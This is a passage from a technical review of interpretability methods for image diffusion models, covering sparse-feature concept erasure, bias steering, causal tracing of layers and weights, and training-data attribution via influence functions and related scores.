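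The extra loss does much less to stop concepts from sharing a feature, because it rewards a feature for firing when its concept is present but doesn't directly penalise it for firing on a similar concept. In the main version of SAEmnesia, cats and dogs still shared their most active feature at ten of the denoising steps, as many as with SAeUron. The labels are also crude, because they mark every place in a picture of a dog as "dog", including the background.

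In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured how much the feature patterns of different concepts overlap and designed a loss to reduce that overlap. They computed the average feature pattern for each concept in an ordinary autoencoder and found that 93 percent of samples were closest to the average for their own concept. But the averages were very similar, scoring 0.73 on a measure where lower means more distinct. The patterns were thus different enough to identify a concept but overlapped too much to suppress one without affecting others.

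Their method, SAEParate, combines the feature vectors from all the places in a picture, giving more weight to places with high cross-attention to the concept's words. It scales the result to length 1 and calls it u. For two samples of the same concept, u and u′, the extra loss is

contrastive loss = −log [exp(u · u′ / τ) / Σ exp(u · uₖ / τ)]

The sum runs over all the other samples in the batch, and τ is 0.07. If u has a similarity of 0.9 with u′ and 0.7 with the only other sample, which shows a different concept, the loss is about 0.06. If the second similarity falls to 0.1, the loss is practically zero. Training therefore makes patterns for the same concept more similar and patterns for different concepts less similar. Kim and colleagues also gave the encoder an extra nonlinear layer, because a single matrix has limited ability to separate overlapping patterns.

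With both changes, every sample was closest to the right average, and the similarity between averages fell from 0.73 to 0.06. However, the autoencoder became less accurate, missing 21.7 percent of the variation instead of 17.2. Kim and colleagues also tested the changes separately, training on an eighth of the usual prompts. The contrastive loss alone raised the removal rate from 58 to 84 percent, but the similarity between averages only fell from 0.73 to 0.71. Better removal therefore doesn't depend only on reducing the kind of sharing measured by this similarity.

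The results for removing objects from UnlearnCanvas pictures, in percent, are:

| Method | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, as published | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 90.0 |
| SAeUron, rerun by Cassano and colleagues | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 |
| SAeUron, rerun by Kim and colleagues | 77.4 | 95.7 | 95.2 | 89.4 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 |
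| SAEParate | 95.2 | 95.9 | 94.3 | 95.1 |

Cassano and colleagues report that SAEmnesia improves on SAeUron by 9.2 points, but they compare it with their own rerun of SAeUron. The gain over SAeUron's published figures is only 1.6 points, and the other rerun agrees with those figures. Compared with the published results, SAEmnesia removes more of the targeted content but also damages more of the content that should be kept. SAEParate improves removal without the extra damage.

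SAEParate's advantage over SAeUron is largest when the target is a combination, such as dogs in cartoon style, and the model should still draw other cartoons and dogs in other styles. SAeUron removed the target in 63 percent of cases, and scored 17 percent on pictures that match only the style and 76 percent on pictures that match only the object. SAEParate removed it in 94 percent of cases and scored 93 and 92 percent. Removing a stereotype is a similar problem, because the model should still draw both nurses and women. But Kim and colleagues trained the autoencoder with labels for the same combinations they tested, so the result doesn't show that it would separate unlabelled combinations.

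### Tests on harmful content

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the animals, buildings and painting styles in UnlearnCanvas. Nudity is the only kind of harmful content all three methods were tested on.

For nudity, Cywiński and Deja trained an autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 30,000 ordinary image captions plus the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman". They selected features that were active for those two prompts but not for ordinary captions. They generated images from the I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet. The count fell from 743 to 18, while images from ordinary captions kept almost the same quality. About half of the original detections were armpits, bellies and feet, but the more explicit categories fell just as sharply, with detections of female breasts dropping from 266 to 4.

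Nudity was split across many features. According to Cassano and colleagues, SAeUron had to suppress 205 features to get this result. SAEmnesia left 47 detections when it suppressed one feature and 9 when it suppressed two. The two-feature result is better than SAeUron's and uses about a hundredth of the features. However, it required a multiplier of −600, compared with −1 to −20 for objects. An effect produced by such strong suppression is weak evidence of how much the features normally contribute to nudity.

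The features did little to reduce harmful content in general. Cywiński and Deja repeated the I2P test with the Q16 classifier on the six categories other than sexual content. The unmodified model produced inappropriate images 46.9 percent of the time. SAeUron reduced this only to 44.6 percent, while the best of five other erasure methods reduced it to 26.4 percent. With SAeUron, the rate fell for self-harm, shocking images and illegal activity, but rose slightly for hate, harassment and violence.

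Cywiński and Deja's explanation is that the features correspond to visible parts such as ears and whiskers, while hate and harassment have no fixed appearance. This is plausible because a picture of a man threatening someone with a kitchen knife may contain only features that also occur in harmless pictures, and be harmful because of how they are combined. Sparse features would then be a poor guide to such images, even if each one has a clear meaning. The explanation is less convincing for violence, which often involves visible things like blood and weapons.

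Kim and colleagues tested whether features can distinguish nudity by gender, using sexual prompts from I2P and counting only breasts and genitals. The unmodified model produced 340 female detections and 14 male ones. Suppressing the features for "naked woman" reduced the female detections by 74 percent with SAEParate, but by only 26 percent with an ordinary autoencoder trained the same way. They trained on 5,000 captions instead of 30,000, so SAeUron's near-complete removal of nudity probably depends on the setup.

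Suppressing "naked man" with SAEParate eliminated all 14 male detections, but 14 is too few to tell much about the method's reliability. It also reduced female detections by 22 percent, so either the two concepts still shared features or the suppression changed the images in other ways.

None of these tests measured bias, such as the share of women among generated nurses, though Shi and colleagues did so with DiffLens, their method for adjusting internal features. The three erasure methods all started from an already named concept. They show that an investigator who suspects nudity can find features that track it, but they don't show that one could start from an unexpected harmful picture and identify its cause from the active features.

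## Switching features, layers and neurons on and off

To test whether a feature that is active in pictures of women helps generate them, researchers change the feature while the model runs. They have done this with sparse features, whole layers and individual weights. Many of these changes alter the picture, but the studies reach different conclusions about whether a concept has a specific location in the network.

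### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature is necessary for a harm if the harm stops when a researcher switches the feature off. It is sufficient if switching it on brings about the harm in a run that would otherwise have been free of it. For the nurse example, the two tests are

necessity = share of women for "nurse" − the same share with the feature off

sufficiency = share of women for "person" with the feature on − the same share without it

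Suppose again that women appear in 95 percent of the pictures for "nurse" and 50 percent of those for "person". If switching the feature off lowers the share for "nurse" to 50 percent, the feature is necessary for the whole skew. If switching it on raises the share for "person" to 95 percent, the feature is sufficient to produce the skew. A feature can be sufficient but not necessary if another feature can also produce the skew, and necessary but not sufficient if it works only in combination with others.

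The results also depend on what "off" and "on" mean. Switching a feature off can mean setting it to zero, to its average level, or to its level in a different run. Switching it on can mean setting it to a level it reaches in ordinary pictures or to one many times higher. A large enough change to the model's activations in almost any direction will alter the picture, so a sufficiency test reveals little about how the model normally works unless the change stays within the normal range.

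### Amplifying the features for gender

DiffLens, the method Shi and colleagues used to balance the face model, works on the middle layer of the U-Net, where the image grid is coarsest. They trained one sparse autoencoder for all denoising steps, with 4,096 features for the face model and 5,120 for Stable Diffusion. They also trained a small classifier to read a person's apparent gender, age or race from the same layer. To find the features for men, say, they give each feature i the score

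score = (sᵢ − sᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂sᵢ dα

Here F is the probability the classifier assigns to "male", s is the list of feature activations, and s′ is a baseline, which is zero for the face model. The integral averages the gradient along the straight path s′ + α(s − s′) from the baseline to the actual activations.

The averaging matters because a confident classifier hardly responds to small changes. Suppose F depends on one feature's activation s through the sigmoid function, F = σ(2s − 4), and s is 6. Raising s from 0 to 6 increases F from 0.02 to almost 1, but the curve is nearly flat at 6, so multiplying the gradient there by the activation gives only 0.004. Integrating the gradient from 0 to 6 gives 0.98, the whole increase.

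Shi and colleagues add up each feature's scores over 1,000 generated images and all denoising steps, then keep the 30 highest-scoring features. The gradient runs only through the small classifier, not the rest of the image model, so the score identifies the features the classifier relies on. Only the intervention can show whether the finished image also depends on them.

The intervention multiplies the chosen features for gender by 1.4 to 1.5, those for old people by 3, those for Black people by 5, and those for Asian and Indian people by 1.5. In Stable Diffusion, it picks one class at random for each batch of images and amplifies only that class's features. It balances the output by boosting underrepresented classes without switching off the majority's features, so it mainly tests whether the features are sufficient to produce a class.

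They measured the results on 10,000 faces from the face model, and on 500 images for each of four occupations from Stable Diffusion. These are the fairness discrepancies, where zero means an even split:

| Trait | Face model, before | Face model, after | Stable Diffusion, before | Stable Diffusion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.226 | 0.002 | 0.564 | 0.046 |
| Age | 0.592 | 0.401 | 0.752 | 0.049 |
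| Race | 0.718 | 0.447 | 0.558 | 0.401 |

For gender in Stable Diffusion, this is a change from roughly 90/10 to 53/47. If half of the batches amplified each gender, the features must have a strong effect. The batches that amplified the majority gender would still have shown it in at least 90 percent of their pictures, so the other batches must have shown the minority gender in more than 80 percent of theirs.

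The result for race is much weaker, although the model can evidently draw a more balanced set of people, since two other methods that Shi and colleagues tested brought the discrepancy for race down to 0.198 and 0.175. Shi and colleagues suggest that uneven data and the difficulty of judging race from a picture may explain the weak result. The multiplication could be another reason, because multiplying a feature that is at zero leaves it at zero. If the features for Indian faces never become active while the model draws a firefighter, DiffLens cannot amplify them.

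An ablation on the face model separates the two parts of the method. The researchers selected either ordinary neurons or sparse features, and chose them either by activity or by attribution score:

| What they adjusted | Gender discrepancy, most active | Gender discrepancy, highest score | Similarity to the original image, most active | Similarity to the original image, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
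| Neurons | 0.190 | 0.072 | 0.806 | 0.860 |
| Sparse features | 0.303 | 0.002 | 0.939 | 0.948 |

The attribution score accounts for most of the improvement in balance, while the autoencoder mainly limits changes to the rest of the picture. The number of features matters little, since ten already reduced the discrepancy to 0.003.

### Causes of bias or parts of a face

To find out what the features represent, Shi and colleagues changed them one at a time and looked at the pictures. One feature gave people short hair and another a moustache. Others turned the head to the side or lowered it. The side pose was associated with both gender and age, because the model often drew older men that way.

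Amplifying a moustache feature predictably yields more pictures that a classifier labels as men, because a moustache is part of how the model depicts a man. The bias lies one step earlier, in whatever makes the word "nurse" activate such features so rarely. DiffLens can offset that tendency without showing where it comes from. Shi and colleagues describe gender as a compound concept whose features capture some of its aspects.

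The training data leave the same gap. For Stable Diffusion, the autoencoder learned from images whose prompts stated the person's gender, age or race as well as the occupation. Its features may therefore represent what the model does when a prompt asks for a man, and using them to explain what it does when the prompt doesn't specify a gender requires a further assumption. A more direct test would compare the features' activations for "nurse" and "person" with the same seeds, then set the activations for "nurse" to their levels for "person". If the share of women fell to 50 percent, the features would be necessary for the word "nurse" to produce the skew toward women.

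Treating every feature that predicts gender as a fault to correct is also risky. Short hair and a sideways pose are distinct from gender, and Shi and colleagues show pictures in which they vary these features independently of it. A method that adds men by amplifying short hair and sideways poses could balance the gender count while making the men look more alike.

### When suppression damages the picture

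Erasure methods change features much more strongly than DiffLens does for gender, with multipliers such as −20 or even −600. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) measured how this steering affects the network. They tested SAeUron, their own earlier method SAEmnesia, the label-trained autoencoder G-SAE, and an autoencoder for SDXL Turbo. They recorded activations with and without steering while the model drew each object in the UnlearnCanvas benchmark.

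At the median multiplier, 19 to 84 percent of the steered values fell outside the original range. Steering also made the activation vectors too long. Their normal length is around 100, but some reached 1,000, and with G-SAE almost none had a normal length.

Steering damaged many of the images. A vision-language model found grey blobs, blank areas or ghostly outlines in 1 to 2 percent of the unmodified models' images and in 43 to 61 percent of the steered ones. People found more damage than the model did. On a subset of 150 images, 18 annotators marked 91 percent of SAEmnesia's images as damaged, while the vision-language model marked 40 percent.

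Cassano and colleagues then used the features only to detect the unwanted concept, and changed the image by a method they call patch replacement. At each denoising step, the method marks every place in the image grid where a feature for the concept is more active than its average. It extends the marked area by one place in each direction, then overwrites each marked vector with a copy of one from a randomly chosen unmarked place in the same image. To remove a horse from a field, for example, it fills the horse's area with activations from the field and sky. Because the model itself produced the copied vectors, they stay much closer to its normal range.

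The average score in this table combines removal of the target, recognition of other objects and recognition of styles. (The figures for SDXL Turbo leave out styles.)

| Autoencoder | Values out of range when steered | Damaged images, steering | Damaged images, replacement | Average score, steering | Average score, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 57.0% | 16.3% | 82.29 | 84.35 |
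| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 91.51 | 93.45 |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 43.1% | 22.5% | 89.94 | 95.33 |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 61.0% | 8.0% | 49.74 | 50.24 |

The best result, 95.33 percent, is only slightly above the 95.1 percent that SAEParate reached by steering features it had trained to overlap less. The advantage of replacement is clearer in the damage figures, which the benchmark's scores don't measure. But replacement isn't equally reliable in every case. For SAeUron, the share of damaged images fell from 98 to 4 percent for birds but stayed at 31 percent for humans. With SDXL Turbo, replacement removed the target from only 14 percent of the images.

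A grey blob passes the benchmark's removal test as well as a clean picture of an empty field does. This makes SAEmnesia's low nudity count after it suppressed one feature hard to interpret, because the vision-language model found damage in 98 percent of those images. Some of the nudity may have disappeared because the feature carried it, and some because little of the picture was left to detect, but the count can't separate these effects.

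Replacement avoids most of that ambiguity, but it overwrites everything at the marked places, including colour, texture and any other object there. Removing the object this way therefore shows that those places held the information needed to draw it. It doesn't show that the features held that information, because they may only have marked the right area. Cassano and colleagues removed the target from 49 percent of the images when they replaced only the places marked by SAeUron's features, and from 85 percent when they also replaced the neighbouring places. This suggests that the features didn't mark the whole area.

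The model can also still draw the object. Adding five tokens optimised to bring the object back cut the removal rate for SAEmnesia's features with replacement from 91 to 56 percent.

### Restoring one layer at a time

Earlier research looked for the layers that carry a concept. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing, a technique from language models. They first run a prompt such as "a dog in the style of Van Gogh" and save every layer's activations. Then they run it again with random noise added to the vector for "Van Gogh", so that the style disappears. Finally, they repeat this second run but copy one layer's saved activations into it at every denoising step. If the style returns, that layer's activations are sufficient to restore it.

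Basu and colleagues did this for each of the 70 layers in Stable Diffusion's U-Net, using hundreds of prompts about objects, styles and colours, and another set about actions. They used CLIP to score how well each picture matched the original prompt, and based the threshold for success on human ratings of a small sample. Many layers met the threshold, but which ones did so depended on the type of concept. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, while a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. They concluded that knowledge in the U-Net is spread over many layers.

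They also concluded that cross-attention layers are mostly unimportant, which is harder to accept. In this U-Net the prompt can reach the image only through cross-attention, so these layers must matter together. When one of them is restored, the others still receive the damaged word, so testing single layers will miss any information that enters a little through each layer.

In the text encoder, by contrast, only the first self-attention layer could restore a concept, and only at the last token of the word or phrase. Basu and colleagues confirmed this by editing the layer's weights with a formula that takes less than a second to compute. The edit removed styles and objects, but the same edit to any of the other 11 self-attention layers did not.

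Only some models have this single location. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), a follow-up led by Basu, found it in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 but not in SDXL or DeepFloyd IF. The paper suggests that it arises only when a model uses a single CLIP text encoder. In SDXL's image network, about 5 percent of the layers could restore a concept, far fewer than in the earlier versions. Someone who finds where "nurse" acts in one model therefore can't assume it acts in the same place in another.

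### Removing individual weights

Layers are large, and a concept could occupy a small part of each. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, scored every weight in the linear layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net. Testing the weights one at a time would take far too long, so they estimate the effect of setting a group of them to zero:

J(all weights) − J(group removed) ≈ sum over the group of wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ

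For erasure, J measures how much the model's noise guess changes when the prompt names the concept instead of being empty. The lower J is, the more the model ignores the word "naked". Each weight's score is its value times its gradient, so a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, and removing it should lower J by about 0.1. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for all weights. In 1,000 trials with random groups of weights, the estimated changes in J correlated well with the actual changes, but random groups are an easier test than the weights with extreme scores that the method relies on.

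Nguyen and colleagues removed the top 0.075 percent of weights for "naked" and generated images from the I2P prompts. The number of exposed body parts fell from 798 to 43, and images from ordinary captions matched their prompts as well as before. This is good evidence that the weights were necessary for most of the nudity, and unlike steering, removing them caused no apparent general damage.

They also found weights with negative scores, which seem to suppress a concept. When they removed the 0.1 percent of weights with the most negative scores for "naked", the count rose from 798 to 991. Doing the same for chain saws raised the share of recognisable chain saws from 69 to 98 percent. Someone searching for the components that produce nudity would miss these weights, even though they affect how often it appears.

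Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge is localised, apparently contradicting Basu and colleagues. But Nguyen's team limited the share of weights they removed from each row of every linear layer, which spread the removals over the whole U-Net. Both findings can be true if a concept depends on few weights in any one layer but on many layers, in which case "localised" refers only to the number of weights and not to their location.

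They also hypothesise that removing a concept's weights stops the model generating that concept and leaves other concepts unaffected. The tests only partly support these claims. On ten kinds of object, removing 0.1 percent of the weights cut recognition of the target from an average of 78 percent to 2 percent, but recognition of the other nine kinds also fell, from 78 to 71 percent. When attackers optimised prompts with full access to the edited model, it still produced nudity in 68 to 69 percent of cases. The removed weights were necessary for generating nudity from ordinary prompts, but the remaining weights could be enough if something else activated them.

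Nguyen and colleagues point out that, in research on language models, editing layers that causal tracing had not singled out could also change stored facts. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the model stored the information in the edited part.

### The layers that write words

A picture can also be harmful because of the words in it. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) prompted five image generators, four of them diffusion models, to draw offensive words. A program that reads text in images, combined with a toxicity classifier, flagged 91 percent of the pictures from FLUX, 76 percent from Stable Diffusion 3 and 50 percent from SDXL. The lower rates are partly due to misspellings that people could still recognise.

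Text drawn inside images has the clearest location in the model of anything in this section. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used pairs of prompts that differed in the word requested, such as signs that say "STOP" and "Love". While the model drew the first sign, they gave one attention layer the text information from the second prompt. Three of the 70 layers they tested in SDXL determined the word, as did one of 22 in DeepFloyd IF and one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. These layers hold less than 1 percent of each model's parameters.

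The layers respond only to the word. When the second prompt also replaced the sign with, for example, a book cover, the picture kept its sign and changed only the lettering. Staniszewski and colleagues scored how well the letters in the picture matched each word, from 0 to 1. In Stable Diffusion 3, the match with the original word fell from 0.54 to 0.27, close to the chance level of 0.23. The match with the new word rose only from 0.23 to 0.33. The layer therefore looks necessary for the old word but only partly sufficient for the new one. In SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, the match with the new word improved much more, by about three quarters or more of the possible gain.

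They then used the layers as a safeguard on 400 prompts with offensive words, sending a harmless substitute to those layers alone. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the text in Stable Diffusion 3's pictures scored 0.018, against 0.571 for Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the whole image away from unsafe content. Replacing the word in the entire prompt worked about as well, scoring 0.015, but changed more of the picture.

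These layers also produce harmless words, so they aren't the source of the offence, and nobody has found a part of the model specific to offensive words. Kumar and colleagues looked for neurons of this kind using a method from language models that dampens neurons active in toxic text. Depending on the settings, it either had little effect or garbled all writing. In the best version, a score for how far the drawn text departs from the requested word rose by 2.56 for offensive words and 2.20 for harmless ones. Damping worked best in the text encoder, but they recommend retraining the encoder rather than damping its neurons.

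### Stereotypes in diffusion transformers

Most of these methods were built for U-Nets. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, looked for the layers that carry stereotypes in two transformers, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They used pairs of prompts with the same occupation and seed but a different gender or race. During the early part of the first run, they replaced one layer's output for the image tokens with its output from the second run. The layer's score is

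causal score = 1 − perceptual distance to the second picture

Chen and colleagues use the term "hubs" for a few layers that stood out in each model. They chose layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev, and layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. From attention patterns, they infer that the early hubs set the layout, the middle ones take up the gender or race word, and the late ones spread the result over the picture. For the middle hubs, they multiply the attention on a word by the length of its value vector, which corrects a weakness of ordinary cross-attention maps but is still a correlational measure.

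Two features of the design make the link to stereotypes less direct. First, the prompts state the person's gender or race, so the hubs are where the model follows an explicit request, whereas stereotypes arise when the prompt leaves these details out. Second, the score compares whole images, and Wu and colleagues found that changing a gender word in older models also changes the surroundings. A layer that carries only background information could therefore score well.

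Chen and colleagues then learned a direction for each trait at each hub. They added it during early denoising, then rescaled the activations to their original length. Rescaling prevents the overlong vectors seen in erasure, but not every unusual activation. They tested this method on 100 occupations that they hadn't used to find the hubs. Their fairness score is 1 for an even split and 0 if only one group appears. The gender score rose from 0.084 to 0.600 in FLUX.1-dev and from 0.113 to 0.597 in Stable Diffusion 3. In both models, this is roughly a change from a 95/5 split to 70/30.

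An ablation on Stable Diffusion 3 shows how much of this depends on the hubs:

| Intervention | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Learned directions at the hubs | 0.597 | 0.656 |
| Learned directions at random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 |
| Learned directions at the bottom layers | 0.303 | 0.290 |
| Simple difference between the two runs as the direction | 0.090 | 0.183 |

Chen and colleagues see this as confirmation that control over stereotypes is concentrated in the hubs. But pushing at random layers gave about two thirds of the improvement for both gender and race, and matched or slightly exceeded the hubs on image quality and agreement with the prompt. Random layers might do better with a stronger push, since a stronger push at the hubs raised the gender score from 0.467 to 0.621. The direction of the push mattered more than the layer, since using the plain difference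 between the two runs achieved almost nothing. The hubs are therefore good places to intervene, but the evidence that stereotypes are located there is weak.

These transformers process text and image tokens together, which may explain why interventions work at so many layers. In Stable Diffusion 3, Chen and colleagues compared the text tokens of prompts that named only an occupation with those of prompts that added a stereotypical or counter-stereotypical gender or race. The neutral tokens quickly became more similar to the stereotypical ones. When the researchers steered only the image tokens, the text tokens moved in the opposite direction, so the partly generated image influences how the model represents the words. If a stereotype passes back and forth between text and image at every layer, an intervention can interrupt it at many layers, and success at one layer is weak evidence that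 the stereotype originates there.

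## Estimating which training images influenced an output

A network's layers encode a stereotype only because the network learned it in training. Training data attribution tries to trace an output back to individual training images, and most methods try to estimate how the output would have differed if the model had never seen a given image. In *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Dai and Gifford (2023) test this by removing a training image's influence and generating the picture again with all the same random noise.

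Training an ensemble of models avoids retraining a model for every image. Each training image gets its own code of zeros and ones, and model number i trains only on the images with a one in position i. To generate a picture, the ensemble averages its models' noise estimates at each step. Dropping the models trained on an image removes that image's influence. All codes contain the same number of ones, so each of the other images is still in the training set of at least one remaining model. Twenty models were enough for 60,000 small photographs.

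Dai and Gifford tested the idea on handwritten digits, giving all images of a digit the same code. Dropping the models that had seen the generated digit changed the picture to a different digit 93 percent of the time, but dropping the models that had seen some other digit also changed it 43 percent of the time. Each removal left only four of the seven models, so the smaller ensemble may account for some of these changes. The method also needs 10 to 50 times the usual resources and can't be applied to an existing model. For existing models, researchers use gradients to estimate the effect of removing training images.

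### The influence function

The standard estimate is the influence function, which Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, adapted to image generators. Let L(θ) be the average loss over N training images for a model with weights θ, and ℓⱼ(θ) the loss on image j. Training looks for the weights that minimise L. Giving image j slightly less importance, by an amount η, changes the function to minimise:

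L(θ) − η · ℓⱼ(θ)

Setting η to 1/N takes the image out entirely. The gradient of L is zero at the old minimum. After a small shift Δθ it is about H · Δθ, where H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of L. The gradient of the new function must be zero at the new minimum, so

H · Δθ − η · gⱼ ≈ 0, which gives Δθ ≈ η · H⁻¹ · gⱼ

Here gⱼ is the gradient of the loss on image j. The last step is to choose a number that describes the output, such as the model's loss on the generated picture. If its gradient is g, removing image j changes it by

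change in output ≈ (1/N) · gᵀ · H⁻¹ · gⱼ

The training gradient gⱼ gives the direction and strength of the image's pull on the weights. The inverse curvature converts this pull into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat, since moving the weights that way raises the loss on the other images only slightly. The output gradient converts the weight change into a change in the output.

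A model with two weights shows why the curvature matters. Suppose H is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5, so its inverse has entries 0.5 and 2. The output gradient is (1, 1), image A has the gradient (2, 0) and image B has (0, 1). Leaving out the factor 1/N, the scores are

A: 1 · 0.5 · 2 + 1 · 2 · 0 = 1

B: 1 · 0.5 · 0 + 1 · 2 · 1 = 2

A plain dot product of the gradients gives 2 for A and 1 for B, which reverses the order. A has the larger gradient, but it acts on a weight that the rest of the data tightly constrain. If the output measure is the loss on the generated picture and there are 1,000 training images, removing B should raise that loss by 0.002, making the picture slightly less likely.

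The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum and that removing training images changes the weights only a little. Neural networks don't have a unique minimum, and developers often stop training early. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (Scarvelis and Solomon, 2025) cites earlier findings that influence estimates in deep learning depend heavily on the network's settings. The formula also adds up the scores of several images, so it can't account for redundancy among near-duplicates.

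### Making the calculation affordable

The curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) trained a small network on photographs 32 pixels wide, and even that network has 35.7 million weights. Its full curvature matrix would have 1.3 quadrillion entries and take up about five petabytes, and it would then have to be inverted.

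TRAK, a method for classifiers that researchers have adapted to diffusion models, shrinks the gradients first. It multiplies every gradient by the same matrix of random numbers, which can turn 35.7 million numbers into 32,768. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve dot products, so the short gradients can stand in for the long ones. TRAK then estimates the curvature from the short gradients themselves. If φ is the short gradient for the output, φⱼ the one for image j, and Φ the table of short gradients for all training images, the score for a diffusion model is

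φᵀ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φⱼ

The matrix to invert now has about a billion entries, which is manageable.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues simplify the curvature instead. They treat each layer separately, ignoring how weights in different layers interact, and approximate its curvature by the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. This product contains every entry of one matrix multiplied by every entry of the other. One matrix describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have two million between them. Inverting the product only requires inverting the two small matrices.

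Both approaches add a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal of the matrix they invert, which keeps the inversion stable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that TRAK and a variant often fail if this constant is too small, whereas their own method works with almost any sufficiently small value. This is a practical advantage because tuning the constant requires retraining many models, which the estimate is meant to avoid.

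Both shortcuts still require computing gradients for every training image at several denoising steps. According to *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026), this can take nearly as much computation as training the model.

### What to measure when the output is a picture

A classifier outputs a probability for its answer, which an investigator can use as the output measure. A diffusion model outputs a picture without its probability, and calculating that probability and its gradient takes a lot of computation. Researchers therefore use a proxy, usually the training loss on the generated picture. A low loss suggests that the model assigns the picture a high probability.

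Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to predict how removing training images would change a lower bound on a generated picture's log-probability. Their predictions were better when they used the gradient of the ordinary loss instead of the gradient of the bound itself. They also predicted that many removals would lower the loss on the generated picture, but in practice removals mostly raised it. They conclude that influence functions can find important images but don't reliably predict the size of the change.

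Scarvelis and Solomon predict the change in the picture instead. For any set of training images, a formula gives the noise guess that minimises the loss exactly, so they can calculate how that guess would shift if some images gained weight. They then follow the shift through all the denoising steps. In one test, they gave photographs of old men a tenth of the weight in a face model's training data and retrained it. The median correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the pictures was 0.46, and a similar test on handwritten characters gave 0.31. The approach is limited because a model that minimised the loss exactly would only reproduce its training images, while real networks make new pictures because they don't reach that minimum.

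### The step and the noise

The loss also depends on the denoising step, and gradients are much larger at some steps than at others. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed how this distorts the scores of TracIn, a simpler method that ignores curvature and sums dot products of gradients from several points in training. Training picks a random step for each image, and TracIn uses the gradient from that step. An image can therefore get a high score for every output just because its randomly chosen step produced a large gradient.

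The test used a model trained on 10,000 paintings. For 500 paintings with scores near zero for a given output, recalculating the scores at the step with the longest gradient changed their rank by an average of 4,287 places.

Xie and colleagues rescale the gradients so that their length no longer dominates the influence estimate. Suppose the output gradient is (1, 0), one training image has the gradient (0.9, 0.1), and another, measured at a noisier step, has (2, 10). The dot products with the output gradient are 0.9 and 2, so the second image ranks higher. After each gradient is rescaled to length 1, the dot products are 0.99 and 0.20, and the first image ranks higher because its gradient points in almost the same direction as the output's. Rescaling can also remove useful information, since an unusual image may have a long gradient for reasons relevant to its influence.

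Averaging over steps also discards information. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, give the example of a generated watercolour of a dog, where one training image may contribute mainly to the dog and another to the style. Both could get the same overall score even if they influenced the output at different steps.

If the output and a training image receive different random noise, part of the difference between their gradients comes from the noise. Averaging over many draws of the noise reduces this effect, and some newer methods use the same draws for every image.

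### A wrong loss that worked better

To compare methods, researchers usually calculate the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. They draw many random subsets of the training data, often half the images each, and retrain the model on each one. They then measure the loss of every retrained model on the same generated picture. The attribution method predicts these results by adding up the scores of the images in each subset:

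LDS = rank correlation of (sum of scores in each subset) with (measured result for each subset)

The result is averaged over many pictures. A method gets 100 percent if it orders the subsets perfectly and about zero if it assigns scores at random. Only the order counts, so a method can do well even if all its predictions are ten times too large.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, used the LDS to test TRAK and found that it did better with gradients of ‖ε̂‖² than with gradients of the obvious choice, the training loss ‖ε − ε̂‖². Here ε is the true noise and ε̂ is the model's guess, so the preferred function ignores the true noise. On 5,000 photographs of two kinds of object, the change raised the LDS for generated pictures from 12.1 to 22.6 percent, even though the test still measured changes in the ordinary loss. A lower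 bound on the log-probability, which seems better justified than either, scored only 3.8 percent. The theory doesn't explain these results, and the researchers, who called the modified method D-TRAK, left the reason open.

Lin and colleagues offered an explanation. The loss compares a model's guess with the true noise, so it can miss a difference between two models. Suppose the true noise is 5, the original model guesses 4 and the retrained model guesses 6. Both have a squared error of 1, so the loss doesn't change, but the squared guess rises from 16 to 36. D-TRAK's measure can fail too, since the guesses (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the same squared length. Their method, the Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS), aims directly at the difference between the two models:

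average of ‖ε̂(original model) − ε̂(retrained model)‖²

Lin and colleagues' method estimates a training image's influence from gradients and curvature, without retraining. In a small check with actual removals, they left 1,000 random images out of training and regenerated 60 pictures. The change in the pictures correlated more strongly with the change in the model's predicted noise (0.49) than with the change in its loss (0.26).

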